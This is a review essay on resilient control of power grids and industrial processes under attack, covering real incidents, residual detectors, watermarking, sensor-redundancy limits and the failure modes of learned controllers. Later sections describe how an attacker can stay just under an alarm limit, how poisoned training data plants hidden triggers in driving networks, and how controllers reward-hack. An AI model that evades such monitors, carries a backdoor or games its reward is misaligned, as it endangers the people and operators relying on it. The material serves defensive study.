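Error integrals describe a disturbance that has already begun. An operator would rather know in advance how large a disturbance the system could withstand. Phillips, Alam and colleagues (2022) calculate this in *An Operational Resilience Metric to Evaluate Inertia and Inverter-based Generation* for a small power grid with a demand of 92 megawatts (MW).

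The generators in gas-fired and hydroelectric stations spin in step with the grid's frequency, which is 60 Hz in the United States. If one station goes offline, the remaining generators at first make up the lost power from their rotational energy, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. At about 59.5 Hz, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers. Phillips and colleagues ask how large a sudden loss of power the grid can survive without its frequency falling that low.

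In their first scenario, the machines store 420 MW-seconds of energy, enough to supply 420 MW for one second. Very little of it is usable. Rotational energy varies with the square of the frequency, so at 59.5 Hz the machines still hold

420 × (59.5 / 60)² ≈ 413.03 MW-seconds

and only 6.97 MW-seconds are available above the floor. A loss of P megawatts uses this up in 6.97/P seconds. A loss of 1 MW would leave about seven seconds, and a loss of 7 MW about one.

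Meanwhile, the gas-fired stations increase their output. They need 1 second to react and then add 1 MW every second, so after t seconds they have added t − 1 megawatts. The hydro station is already at full power and cannot help. The largest survivable loss is the one that the gas stations have just matched when the frequency reaches the floor:

6.97 / t = t − 1

The solution is t ≈ 3.19 seconds, which gives a loss of 2.19 MW. The other three scenarios add generation that connects to the grid through electronic inverters, such as solar panels and wind turbines. These sources contribute no rotational energy, but they can supply any power they have in reserve within about a tenth of a second.

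| Scenario | Stored energy (MW-seconds) | Reserve besides gas | Largest survivable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and hydro only | 420 | None | 2.19 MW |
| With 25 MW of inverter-based generation at full output | 350 | None | 1.96 MW |
| Inverter-based generation 10% below its maximum, hydro at 15 of 20 MW | 400 | 2.5 MW inverter-based, 5 MW hydro | 5.82 MW |
| The same with a battery | 400 | As above, plus 5 MW battery | 8.77 MW |

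Adding 25 MW of solar or wind power makes the grid slightly more fragile in the second scenario, even though total capacity grows, because the new sources displace spinning machines and have no reserve at full output. Holding back a tenth of their output helps a great deal in the third scenario, but the hydro station contributes more. With the ramp rates that Phillips and colleagues assume, the hydro station has added about 3.2 MW by the time supply matches demand again, the inverter-based sources 2.5 MW and the gas stations 0.1 MW. In the fourth scenario, the battery supplies its full 5 MW almost immediately.

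Phillips and colleagues call their method conservative. It treats the shortfall as constant until the two curves meet, although every megawatt the gas stations add reduces the shortfall. Accounting for this reduction raises the first result from 2.19 to about 2.87 MW. Both figures are far below the 10 MW rating they assume for each spinning generator, so losing one generator running near full power would mean disconnecting customers. They had not yet tested the metric against a detailed grid simulation.

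The result is the same whether lightning, a hacker or a dispatcher's mistake disconnects the 2 MW. But it is reliable only if the data about the grid are accurate. Suppose that, in the third scenario, a stuck gate keeps the hydro station from raising its output, but the control centre's software still counts the 5 MW of reserve. The real limit is then about 3.4 MW, while the screen shows 5.82 MW.

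### Designing for an attack that succeeds

If nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack, a designer can assume that it will happen and succeed. Idaho National Laboratory built a design method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering on this assumption. According to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), the work began in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own research money, after researchers had concluded that patching every vulnerability in the country's energy infrastructure was impossible. The laboratory tells organisations to accept that if an advanced attacker targets them, "they will be compromised".

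The method has four steps. The owner first decides which outcomes would be intolerable. An electricity company, which can cope with ordinary storm outages, might choose the loss of power to a large share of its customers for more than two days. Engineers then trace which systems, devices and exchanges of information could lead to that outcome. Next, they work out where an attacker would strike and what information the attack would require. Finally, they remove or interrupt the routes such an attack could take, preferably with a physical change.

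In one project, the laboratory and a natural gas company looked for ways an attacker could cut the gas supply to power stations. They started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. Oberhaus reports more than 35 training and security projects with major utilities and defence sites. These numbers reflect demand for the method, but they don't measure how many attacks it has stopped.

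A broader programme, cyber-informed engineering, brings the same thinking into ordinary design work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents it as a complement to existing security standards. Lampe and Gold apply it to a single control loop, where an attacker can falsify the inputs, rewrite the control algorithm or change the commands on their way to the actuator. They advise engineers to consider together which quantity could become dangerous, how far the actuators can push it, and how much the pipes, tanks and walls can withstand.

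For example, if a vessel can hold 10 bar and the only pump connected to it can produce 15, the vessel's safety depends on the controller. If the pump can produce only 8 bar, no command to it can burst the vessel, so the engineer does not need to know how likely a hacker, a tired operator or a badly trained neural network is to send a wrong one.

Ignoring likelihood makes budgeting harder. An owner who assumes that every attack succeeds can rank attacks by the damage they would do, but cannot easily compare spending on preventing one with spending on a flood wall, where the odds can be estimated from records of past floods. Calculating the break-even point partly solves this. If a smaller pump adds $20,000 a year to running costs and would prevent a $10 million accident, it pays for itself on average when the yearly chance of that accident is above 1 in 500. The owner still has to judge the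 likelihood, but deciding whether it is above or below 1 in 500 is easier than estimating a specific figure.

### Disturbances that nobody modelled

All these measures cover only the disturbances or outcomes that someone chose to consider, even though the founders of resilient control designed it to handle unexpected threats. Rieger described six scenarios. Phillips and colleagues consider one sudden imbalance at a time, although an attacker could disconnect a second generator while the grid was still recovering from the loss of the first. Jacobs and Hossain-McKenzie call the construction of their own scenarios "rather ad hoc".

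A list of effects can be much shorter than a list of causes. Engineers don't have to foresee every way to lose 2 MW of generation if they have checked that the grid can survive losing 2 MW. Such tests cover even an attack that nobody has thought of, if its effect falls within the range tested.

This reply works better for delays than for corrupted data, because a delay is a single number and engineers can test the whole range. Jacobs and Hossain-McKenzie tested delays of up to 30 seconds. The resilience cost rose steadily up to about 20 seconds and then began to level off. They attributed the leveling off to the single jump in demand in their simulation, and expected the cost to keep rising on a grid where demand keeps changing. Results for a full range of delays therefore still depend on the other conditions tested.

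Corrupted data have no such range, because there are practically unlimited ways to falsify measurements, and a capable attacker will look for the harmful ones. When Jacobs and Hossain-McKenzie added random noise to the measurements, the controllers worked harder but held the grid almost as steady as before, even when the noise was strong. Reversing the sign of the error signal produced by far the worst result in the study. An engineer who had tested only noise would have concluded that the controllers tolerated corrupted data well.

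Assessors can score how well prepared an organisation is without using scenarios. Petit and colleagues developed an index from 0 to 100 for electricity distributors, based on about 1,200 attributes such as emergency plans, spare equipment and staff training. Preparations that could help in a crisis nobody predicted raise the score. But the attributes' weights depend on the judgement of the people who set them, and Petit and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee that a particular event will do little damage. No utility had committed to a full trial when they published.

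Physical limits cover more unforeseen events than any list of scenarios. The 8-bar pump prevents any falsified reading from bursting the vessel, including readings that nobody has imagined. But it doesn't stop a falsified reading from making the controller add the wrong chemical at a safe pressure.

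## How does a control loop stay safe when its measurements or commands are false?

Rieger's 2010 paper describes a hypothetical chemical reactor run by a single optimising controller. The reactor's sensors report to several other controllers, which relay the readings over the plant's network. When a group of sensors fails but still reports values within the normal range, no alarm sounds, and the optimising controller keeps adjusting the reactor using false readings.

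The usual protections do little against this failure. Fault-detection software doesn't check for it, and triplicated sensors don't help if a fault in one server or wireless access point corrupts all three. An experienced operator might spot the problem, but with no alarm to prompt a closer look, may not do so until other parts of the plant are in trouble and there are several alarms to handle.

The right response also depends on the cause of the false reading. A technician can replace a broken instrument, but if an intruder is forging the readings, the network staff need to cut off the intruder's access. Changing a set point before then may make things worse. Rieger proposed software to combine process readings with security information and tell the two cases apart, but did not specify an algorithm. Control theorists have since developed several methods for parts of the problem.

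### What operators saw in three real attacks

Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, put operators in much the same position as those at Rieger's reactor. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two versions of the attack from the code. The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it shut valves and let the gas pressure in the centrifuges rise. The control room's screens and alarm software received the recording. The plant's own control program kept running and calculated sensible responses to the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect.

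The later version sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again. Langner found no replayed readings in this version, although many accounts say it used them too. The software suspended the normal control program, so any display would have kept showing the last speeds in memory. Langner notes that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

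The extent of Stuxnet's damage is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). But this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, at rates of up to 10% a year, and Langner cautions that the problems reported in 2009 could have had another cause.

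On 23 December 2015, intruders used false commands to open breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The intruders used the companies' own remote-control software, probably with stolen passwords, so the breakers received the same commands an operator would send. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University adds that the intruders took over operators' workstations and then disabled remote control of many substations, which kept the operators from closing the breakers again. At one company, thousands of bogus phone calls stopped customers from reporting outages. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that the companies switched to manual operation and restored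 service within several hours. CISA now advises owners to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

The third case occurred on 29 December 2025, when at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids. Attackers had wrecked the devices that handle communication and remote control, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The farms kept generating electricity throughout, which supports the 2009 precept that controllers close to the process should have some autonomy.

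The same morning, intruders stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and locked staff out with new passwords. A contractor was doing maintenance there, so the plant blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* shows that staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were in the network until about 10:10. Staff reset the controllers, reloaded backups and kept the heating on. The reset erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed in July 2026 for the attacks Poland had disclosed first.

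The heating plant met only half of the 2009 definition of resilient control. It kept operating at an acceptable level, but its staff did not know they were under attack. They were lucky that resetting the controllers was a good response to both a contractor's error and a break-in.

### A model of the attacker

Researchers sort such attacks by how they affect the signals in the loop. False data injection replaces true measurements or commands with plausible false ones. Replay is a simple form in which the attacker resends old but genuine readings. Denial of service stops signals from arriving, or delays them until they are useless. The earlier Stuxnet attack used replay. The Ukrainian attackers combined false commands with denial of service, and the attacks in Poland mainly stopped operators from using their equipment.

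A sensor can give a false reading without anyone breaking into the system. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer-controlled machines, covers fake satellite signals that mislead a vehicle about its position, and attacks on lidar (distance measurement by laser) that create false obstacles or hide real ones. In these cases the software works as designed, but the signal was already false when it reached the sensor.

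Much of the theory uses two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + a(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the process at step k, such as its levels and temperatures, u(k) is the set of commands, and y(k) is the set of measurements. A describes how the process changes without commands, B describes how the commands affect it, and C describes which parts of the state each sensor measures. a(k) is what the attacker adds to the measurements, and it is zero for every sensor the attacker has not compromised.

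For the surge tank, x is the volume of liquid in cubic metres and u is the inflow minus the outflow over one minute, so A, B and C all equal 1. If the tank holds 5 cubic metres and loses 0.2 in a minute, it holds 4.8 at the next step. If the gauge still reads 5.0, a is 0.2.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) lets the attack signal *a* take any value. Older methods treat errors as random noise or assume they stay within a known limit, but an attacker has no reason to respect either assumption. The paper assumes a limit only on the number of sensors the attacker controls, so it does not need to know how likely an attack is.

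### Checking readings against the physics

The most common defence compares each measurement with a prediction. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a typical detector. It keeps an estimate of the state, written x̂, and calculates the gap between the measurement and the prediction:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

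This gap is the residual. If it is larger than ordinary noise and disturbances can explain, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise it uses the residual to correct the estimate before the next step:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

The constant L sets how much the measurement shifts the estimate. In the tank example, the detector predicts 4.8 and the gauge reads 5.0, so the residual is 0.2. If ordinary errors never exceed 0.1, the alarm sounds after one minute.

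A higher alarm limit produces fewer false alarms but lets an attacker alter the data more without being detected. A detector that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so even if only 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, staff will get about one a week.

The error an attacker can introduce without triggering the alarm can be calculated. Suppose the alarm limit is 0.1 cubic metres, L is 0.5, and an attacker who controls the tank's only gauge keeps the residual at 0.09. Every minute, the false reading raises the estimate by 0.045 cubic metres relative to the true volume. To hold the estimate at 5 cubic metres, the controller lets out that much extra liquid. After about 111 minutes the tank is empty, but the estimate is still 5 and no alarm has sounded. A test that adds up residuals over time would detect that they are always positive, but the attacker could use a smaller deviation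 and take longer.

A second, uncompromised gauge would change the outcome. Huisman and colleagues show that a hidden attack can distort the estimate by only a limited amount if the uncompromised sensors provide enough information to track the process by themselves. They then calculate every state an undetected attacker could push the process into, and rewrite the controller's equations to make that set as small as possible without changing how the loop behaves in normal operation. They tested the method on a simulation of four linked tanks. If the whole set lies above the resilience threshold, the owner knows that an undetected attack cannot cause unacceptable harm.

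Residuals can also expose false commands. If someone alters a command on its way to a valve, the process will move in a way the model did not predict. The Ukrainian commands would have been harder to catch this way because they came through the control software. A model given the order to open a breaker would have correctly predicted the loss of power. To stop such a command, the system has to check whether the command is safe, whoever sent it.

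When denial of service removes the measurements, the detector can run on its predictions for a while. If the flow meters are uncertain by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the estimated volume in the tank could be wrong by 2 cubic metres after 20 minutes, which is 40% of the contents of a half-full tank.

### Exposing replayed readings

An attacker can pass the residual test by replaying old sensor readings, without knowing the physics of the process. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, a talk on replay attacks, compares this to burglars playing old footage on a security camera's monitor. The attacker only needs to know that the process is in a steady state. Yesterday's readings from a steady tank fit the equations as well as today's, so the residual stays small.

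In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed detecting replayed measurements by having the controller add a small random signal, known as a physical watermark, to its commands. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains that this signal slightly disturbs the process, and the detector checks whether the process responds as its dynamics predict. Recorded measurements contain the response to an old random signal, which doesn't match the new one.

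Suppose a secret coin toss decides each minute whether the tank's controller raises or lowers the outflow by 0.05 cubic metres. With a perfectly precise gauge, a recording would match ten new tosses by chance only once in 1,024 times. Real gauges are noisy, so reliable detection takes more readings. A stronger watermark reduces the number needed but disturbs the process more. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds the best compromise between detection speed and disturbance. The algorithm learns the process's parameters while the loop runs, rather than needing them in advance, and the paper proves that it settles on the best watermark.

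*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that the defence catches attackers who eavesdrop and replay what they record, but not those who also work out a model of the process and use it to evade the detector. An attacker could plausibly build such a model, since Liu and colleagues' own algorithm learns a process from its signals.

Watermarking can also fail if the controller itself is compromised. Stuxnet's code ran inside the controller, between the sensors and the legitimate program, where it could have read the watermark's random signal. A detector on the same controller would have received the same false readings as the alarm software. The detector and the source of the random signal should therefore be on a separate device, preferably one with its own connection to at least some of the sensors.

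### How many false sensors a loop can tolerate

Detecting an attack is easier than knowing the true state during one. Suppose five sensors measure the temperature of a vessel, which is 80 degrees, and an attacker controls two of them:

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Sensor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two false | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Three false | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

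In the first row, an engineer who knows that at most two sensors are false can be sure the temperature is 80, because a temperature of 60 would require three false sensors. In the second row, the same reasoning gives 60, which is wrong. No calculation can fix this, because a vessel at 60 degrees with two false sensors would produce the same five readings. The engineer can still tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, even with four false sensors, as long as the fifth reads differently from them.

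When p sensors measure the same quantity and q of them give false readings, a control loop can recover the true value only if fewer than half the sensors are false (p > 2q).

Most processes have sensors that measure different things, and Fawzi and colleagues found the condition for that general case. Take any two different starting states and call the difference between them z. Then count the sensors whose readings would differ between the two at some point during the first T steps. These are the sensors with a nonzero entry in at least one of

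Cz, CAz, CA²z, …, CA^(T−1)z

A controller can recover the true state despite any q false sensors exactly when every pair of different states produces different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, an attacker who controlled q of them could produce readings that fit both states equally well.

The placement of sensors can therefore matter more than their number. Suppose Tank 1 drains into Tank 2 at a rate that depends on the level in Tank 1. Three gauges on Tank 2 are enough to tolerate one false gauge, even with none on Tank 1, because a different level in Tank 1 soon leads to a different level in Tank 2. Five gauges, with three on Tank 1 and two on Tank 2, cannot tolerate even one false gauge, because a different level in Tank 2 affects only the two gauges there.

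Checking every possible set of false sensors quickly becomes impractical. There are 10 ways to choose two sensors from five, but about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster algorithm, adapted from methods for correcting errors in transmitted data. Their basic theory assumes that measurements are exact and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The second assumption is reasonable if breaking into a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the theory to noisy measurements.

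The limit on how many sensors are false is the harder assumption to meet. Five sensors that send their readings through one server can all become false together, so for this purpose they count as one. Rieger's reactor fails in this way. An owner who wants to tolerate two false sensors needs to know what path the readings take as well as how many sensors there are.

### What changes with a learned controller

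Most of this still applies when a neural network replaces the hand-written controller. A residual test uses the command sent to the valve, whether a PID rule or a network calculated it. Fawzi and colleagues' condition holds for any known input. They also prove that engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. If some controller can stabilise a linear process from attacked measurements, then an estimator can recover the state and pass it to a standard controller.

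The proof guarantees that the controller receives the correct state, but not that a neural network will use it sensibly. The estimator must also be placed between the sensors and the network. If the network was trained on raw readings, software can convert the estimated state back into the readings that uncompromised sensors would have produced.

Methods that use the controller's own equations are harder to apply to other controllers. Huisman and colleagues rewrite those equations, which only works when the controller has a suitable linear form. A watermark can still expose a replay attack, but engineers may have to measure how a network reacts to the noise the watermark adds.

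A learned controller may also move the process into conditions that the model describes poorly. Linear equations are usually good approximations only near the conditions for which engineers derived them. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. If a learned controller finds an efficient but unfamiliar way to run a process, the residuals may grow even without an attack. The owner then has to refine the model or raise the alarm limit, and a higher limit allows a larger attack to stay hidden.

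The defences weaken further when the process model is learned. In conditions outside its training data, a large residual could mean an attack or just unusual weather. If the model retrains every day, as the cooling AI that Luo and colleagues tested did, an attacker might also gradually teach it to treat a false value as normal by shifting the reading very slightly each day. A simple physical balance, such as the surge tank's, needs no training data and is harder to corrupt in this way, so it makes sense to keep one as a check alongside a learned model, even when the model predicts more accurately.

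Camera images are the hardest measurements to check. Software can check some of a car's other measurements against simple physics. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its satellite position jumps by 50 metres in that time, the position is false. But no short equation predicts what a camera will see around the next corner, so software can only compare a new image with data from other sensors. Software can reject an object that moves impossibly fast, and lidar and radar can confirm that an object is there, but they are much less help in deciding whether a roadside sign reads 50 or 80. Attackers can also design small changes to an image to mislead a neural network.

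Bulusu concludes that no single defence is enough, because a detector that compares sensors may miss an attack that alters the process itself, and a controller that tolerates noisy readings may fail when readings arrive late. The survey's four main gaps include learned components without stability guarantees. Even with a perfect detector, something must take control after the alarm, and the learned controller may be a poor choice.

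### Weaknesses found faster than owners can repair them

Keeping intruders out is becoming harder for industrial owners because AI can now help find weaknesses that people have missed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

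Control systems use cryptography to protect remote connections and to check digital signatures on firmware, the software built into a device. If an attacker could forge a manufacturer's signature, a controller would accept malicious firmware. A patch would fix a programming mistake in the signature check, but a flaw in the underlying mathematics would require replacing the signature method on every device that uses it.

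The attackers in Poland did not need to break any cryptography. They logged in to many devices with default passwords and uploaded corrupted firmware to controllers at most of the affected wind and solar farms. The manufacturer had introduced a signature check in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on, and CERT Polska found that none had. Some sites ran versions too old to have the feature. Even the newest version in use had a flaw, fixed only in version 13.7.7, that let an attacker bypass the check. For equipment in this condition, changing the passwords and switching on the existing protections are more urgent than adopting a new signature method.

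The slow pace has practical causes. Rieger observed that owners often expect control systems to run around the clock with at least 99.99% reliability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. An update that requires a restart, and sometimes a visit to a remote site, uses up much of that time. Post-quantum methods also put more load on the equipment. A signature under the NIST standard ML-DSA is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common older type. Sending it over a 9,600-bit-per-second serial link takes two seconds instead of a twentieth of a second. That delay hardly matters for an occasional firmware update, but it rules out signing every reading in a fast loop.

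Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument for companies that can replace their cryptography within months. A substation that waits years for an update benefits much less, because AI finds flaws faster but does not make the update arrive sooner. If other laboratories or criminals find the same flaws, the equipment stays exposed for most of the wait.

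Checks against the physics are useful here because they don't depend on secret keys. A forged level reading with a valid signature still has to agree with the flow meters to escape detection. But if the flow meters rely on the same broken cryptography, an attacker can forge their readings to match, and the sensors again amount to one independent source. A few gauges wired directly to the detector, with no network in between, would still give it readings to check the others against.

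## How do learned controllers fail, and does the resilience approach cover it?

A learned controller can send a harmful command even when its measurements are accurate. Its training may not have covered the situation, someone may have tampered with its training data, or the score that guided its training may have left out something important. Rieger's 2010 ventilation scenario is an early version of this problem in resilient control, and the remedy still works for some of these failures.

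### The blocked damper

In Rieger's scenario, the ventilation system uses air pressure to stop hazardous substances spreading through the building. Pressure is lowest in the most hazardous rooms and highest in the rooms where people work, so air leaks towards the hazard and away from the people. Each hazardous zone has its own pressure controller, and separate PID controllers regulate temperature. The energy-saving neural network adjusts the PID controllers' set points, raising them at night and lowering them for the working day.

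One morning before the workers arrive, a damper (a movable plate in an air duct) fails and blocks most of the exhaust air, so pressure builds in the building. The controller for each hazardous zone closes that zone's inlet to restore its pressure difference. Because the controllers act independently, they cannot keep the zones in balance, and hazardous substances could at times drift into other rooms. The reduced airflow also lets the rooms warm up, so the PID controller supplies more coolant. This freezes the coils because a switch that should have prevented it is in the wrong position. When the working day begins, the network lowers the set points as usual, which increases the demand for cooling further.

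The network made this failure worse by following a routine that was harmless on every day its training had covered, though the network was not the main cause.

Rieger proposed ranking the building's goals, with pressure ahead of temperature. A supervisory layer would restrain the network until the pressures had stabilised and someone had corrected the failure. A trained operator could also have switched off the automation that wasn't helping, but Rieger doubted that owners would pay for operators around the clock unless the risk was great.

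This remedy requires a measurement that shows when the more important goal is at risk and a rule for what to do then, but nobody has to understand the network. Rieger accepted that designers cannot list every abnormal condition, and suggested monitoring for departures from established conditions. That works when the network's mistake comes with a visible disturbance, as it did here, but some failures of learned controllers come without one.

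### Unfamiliar conditions

The ventilation network suffered from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it operates in. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies these shifts by what has changed, such as the state the process starts in, how it responds to commands, or how it appears in sensor readings. The blocked damper changed how the building responded to commands.

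How much a shift matters is hard to predict. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to save money and keep voltages within limits by charging and discharging batteries on simulated local power grids. On a grid with 34 connection points, these learned controllers achieved about 75% of the savings of a conventional optimiser that works from a full model of the grid. On a grid with 69, they achieved 55%. The optimiser took 20 seconds on the smaller grid and 144 seconds on the larger one, while the learned controllers took less than a third of a second.

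The researchers then rewired each grid in six ways, by moving one or two lines or reconnecting a whole branch. Savings mostly stayed close to their original level. On the smaller grid, though, one design's savings fell from 73% to about 55% in both cases where two lines were moved. The design did better when a whole branch was reconnected, so an engineer could not have judged the danger from how large the change looked.

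Moving the controllers to the other grid without retraining hurt performance more. Savings fell to about 50% of the optimiser's on the smaller grid and 30% on the larger one, and voltages went outside their limits more often. One design made electricity more expensive than it would have been with no battery control.

A simple rule can hold up better than a learned controller. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested learned controllers that decide how many copies of a program a computing service should run. One of them never missed its service targets under steady, periodic or gradually rising demand, but missed them 13.7 times under bursts of demand and 19.1 times under a sudden surge. A fixed rule based on current processor use avoided this problem. The paper attributes this to the rule not having been trained on any particular pattern of demand. That explanation slightly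 overstates the advantage of fixed rules, because engineers also tune them for the conditions they expect, and the controller that froze the coils was a fixed PID rule.

*HOFLON* (2025), a paper on start-ups and product changes in process plants, explains that controllers trained on a plant's historical records have difficulty evaluating combinations of conditions and actions that the records do not contain. The records will usually have few examples of recovery from dangerous conditions, because operators try to avoid those conditions.

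Public roads also produce conditions that are rare in training data. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls show that a fleet that drives millions of miles a month can still fail in unusual conditions, but they don't prove distribution shift, because a badly written rule could have caused the same behaviour.

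### Misleading inputs and difficult traffic

An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each reading it receives would push it towards a bad action, then change the reading in that direction. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested this attack on a controller for a simulated local grid with 20 solar installations. Every hour, the controller set the grid's inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value.

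Without an attack, there were 650 voltage violations in 50 simulated days. A simple attack, which calculated only once which direction to change each reading, raised this to 3,000. A stronger attack, which changed the readings in 20 small steps and recalculated the directions after each one, raised it to 5,437. The stronger attack changed only 44% of the readings by the maximum allowed amount, compared with 92% for the simple one, so choosing the false readings well mattered more than making them large.

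Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on falsified readings:

| Controller's training | Violations under the simple attack | Violations under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against the simple attack | 0 | 257 |
| Against the stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

These zeros apply to attacks of the same size and type as those in training. The attacks were also large, with false readings off by up to 10% of the nominal voltage, twice the deviation that the grid allows. A conventional controller that relied on such readings would make mistakes too, but Chung and Zhang did not test one for comparison. These attacks are a form of false data injection, so the physical checks that expose other forged readings also apply to them.

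Those checks don't help when the readings are true and someone else has created the difficult situation. On a road, other vehicles can do this just by the way they drive. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an early case in which Google's self-driving car collided with a bus while changing lanes, after wrongly predicting how other road users would behave. Researchers now train simulated vehicles to find such weaknesses.

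*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three driving programs in aggressive simulated traffic. Two conventional, hand-written programs each failed in 51.43% of the tests, so failures were not limited to learned controllers. The third program, which was partly learned, had a different weakness. It handled low speeds well but was brittle at high speeds, where it did not anticipate the other vehicles' moves. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), simulated opponents also made cars stall at intersections without causing a crash, so an attacker could exploit a car's caution to block a road.

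Training against hostile traffic reduces crashes somewhat. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), cars trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of tests. The rate was 15.95% after training against hostile traffic, and 14.79% when the training used only hostile situations that a car could survive. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Leaving out the unsurvivable situations had a clearer effect on training speed, as cars needed 27% less training to reach a crash rate below 16%.

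### Poisoned training data

Some attackers alter a small part of a controller's training data so that the finished controller behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested this on a driving controller that learned by copying recorded actions. The attack added a trigger to some of the observations in which the recorded driver accelerated. It left the actions unchanged, so anyone checking them would have found nothing wrong. Poisoning 2.31% of the dataset was enough to make the controller accelerate almost every time the trigger appeared, while it still scored well in ordinary driving.

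The trigger can be an ordinary sight on the road. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacked a network that predicts what a car's camera will see next, which the driving software uses to choose the car's actions. The attack poisoned the training data so that the network erased a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions. The software therefore planned for a clear road and kept the car going straight. The attack succeeded in 86.2% of tests with the intended rider, 24.6% with a similar rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Accuracy on ordinary scenes hardly changed.

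Poisoning evades most of what resilient control monitors. The camera image is real, the software runs as installed, and no intruder is on the network. Acceptance tests will miss the trigger unless they include it, and a long record of safe operation may only mean that the trigger has not appeared yet. An owner can guard the training data as carefully as the controller, but Idaho National Laboratory's assumption that a capable attacker will succeed applies to the data too. A lidar that detects the rider independently could still stop the car if its reading overrides the neural network's prediction.

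### Rewards that leave something out

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize a reward, which does not always capture what the designers want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for providing network coverage hovers close to users while its battery runs dangerously low.

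*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts a classification from Pan and colleagues that divides reward errors into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. A misweighted reward covers the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward has an ontological error when it measures a stand-in for the goal, such as the temperature at a thermostat instead of the comfort of the people in the room. It has a scope error when it measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time.

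The battery study by Gao and colleagues illustrates two of these problems. On the larger grid, one design saved $499 with an average of 54 voltage violations, while another saved $466 with an average of 33. Which is better depends on how much a violation matters, and the designers have to assign a numerical weight to violations before training. The reward also penalises bad voltages only at the points where batteries are connected, although the limits apply to the whole grid. A controller could therefore get a perfect voltage score while customers elsewhere received the wrong voltage.

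A reward can also mislead people who judge a controller by it alone. In Chung and Zhang's experiment, the simple attack lowered the controller's reward more than the stronger attack did, even though the stronger attack caused almost twice as many violations.

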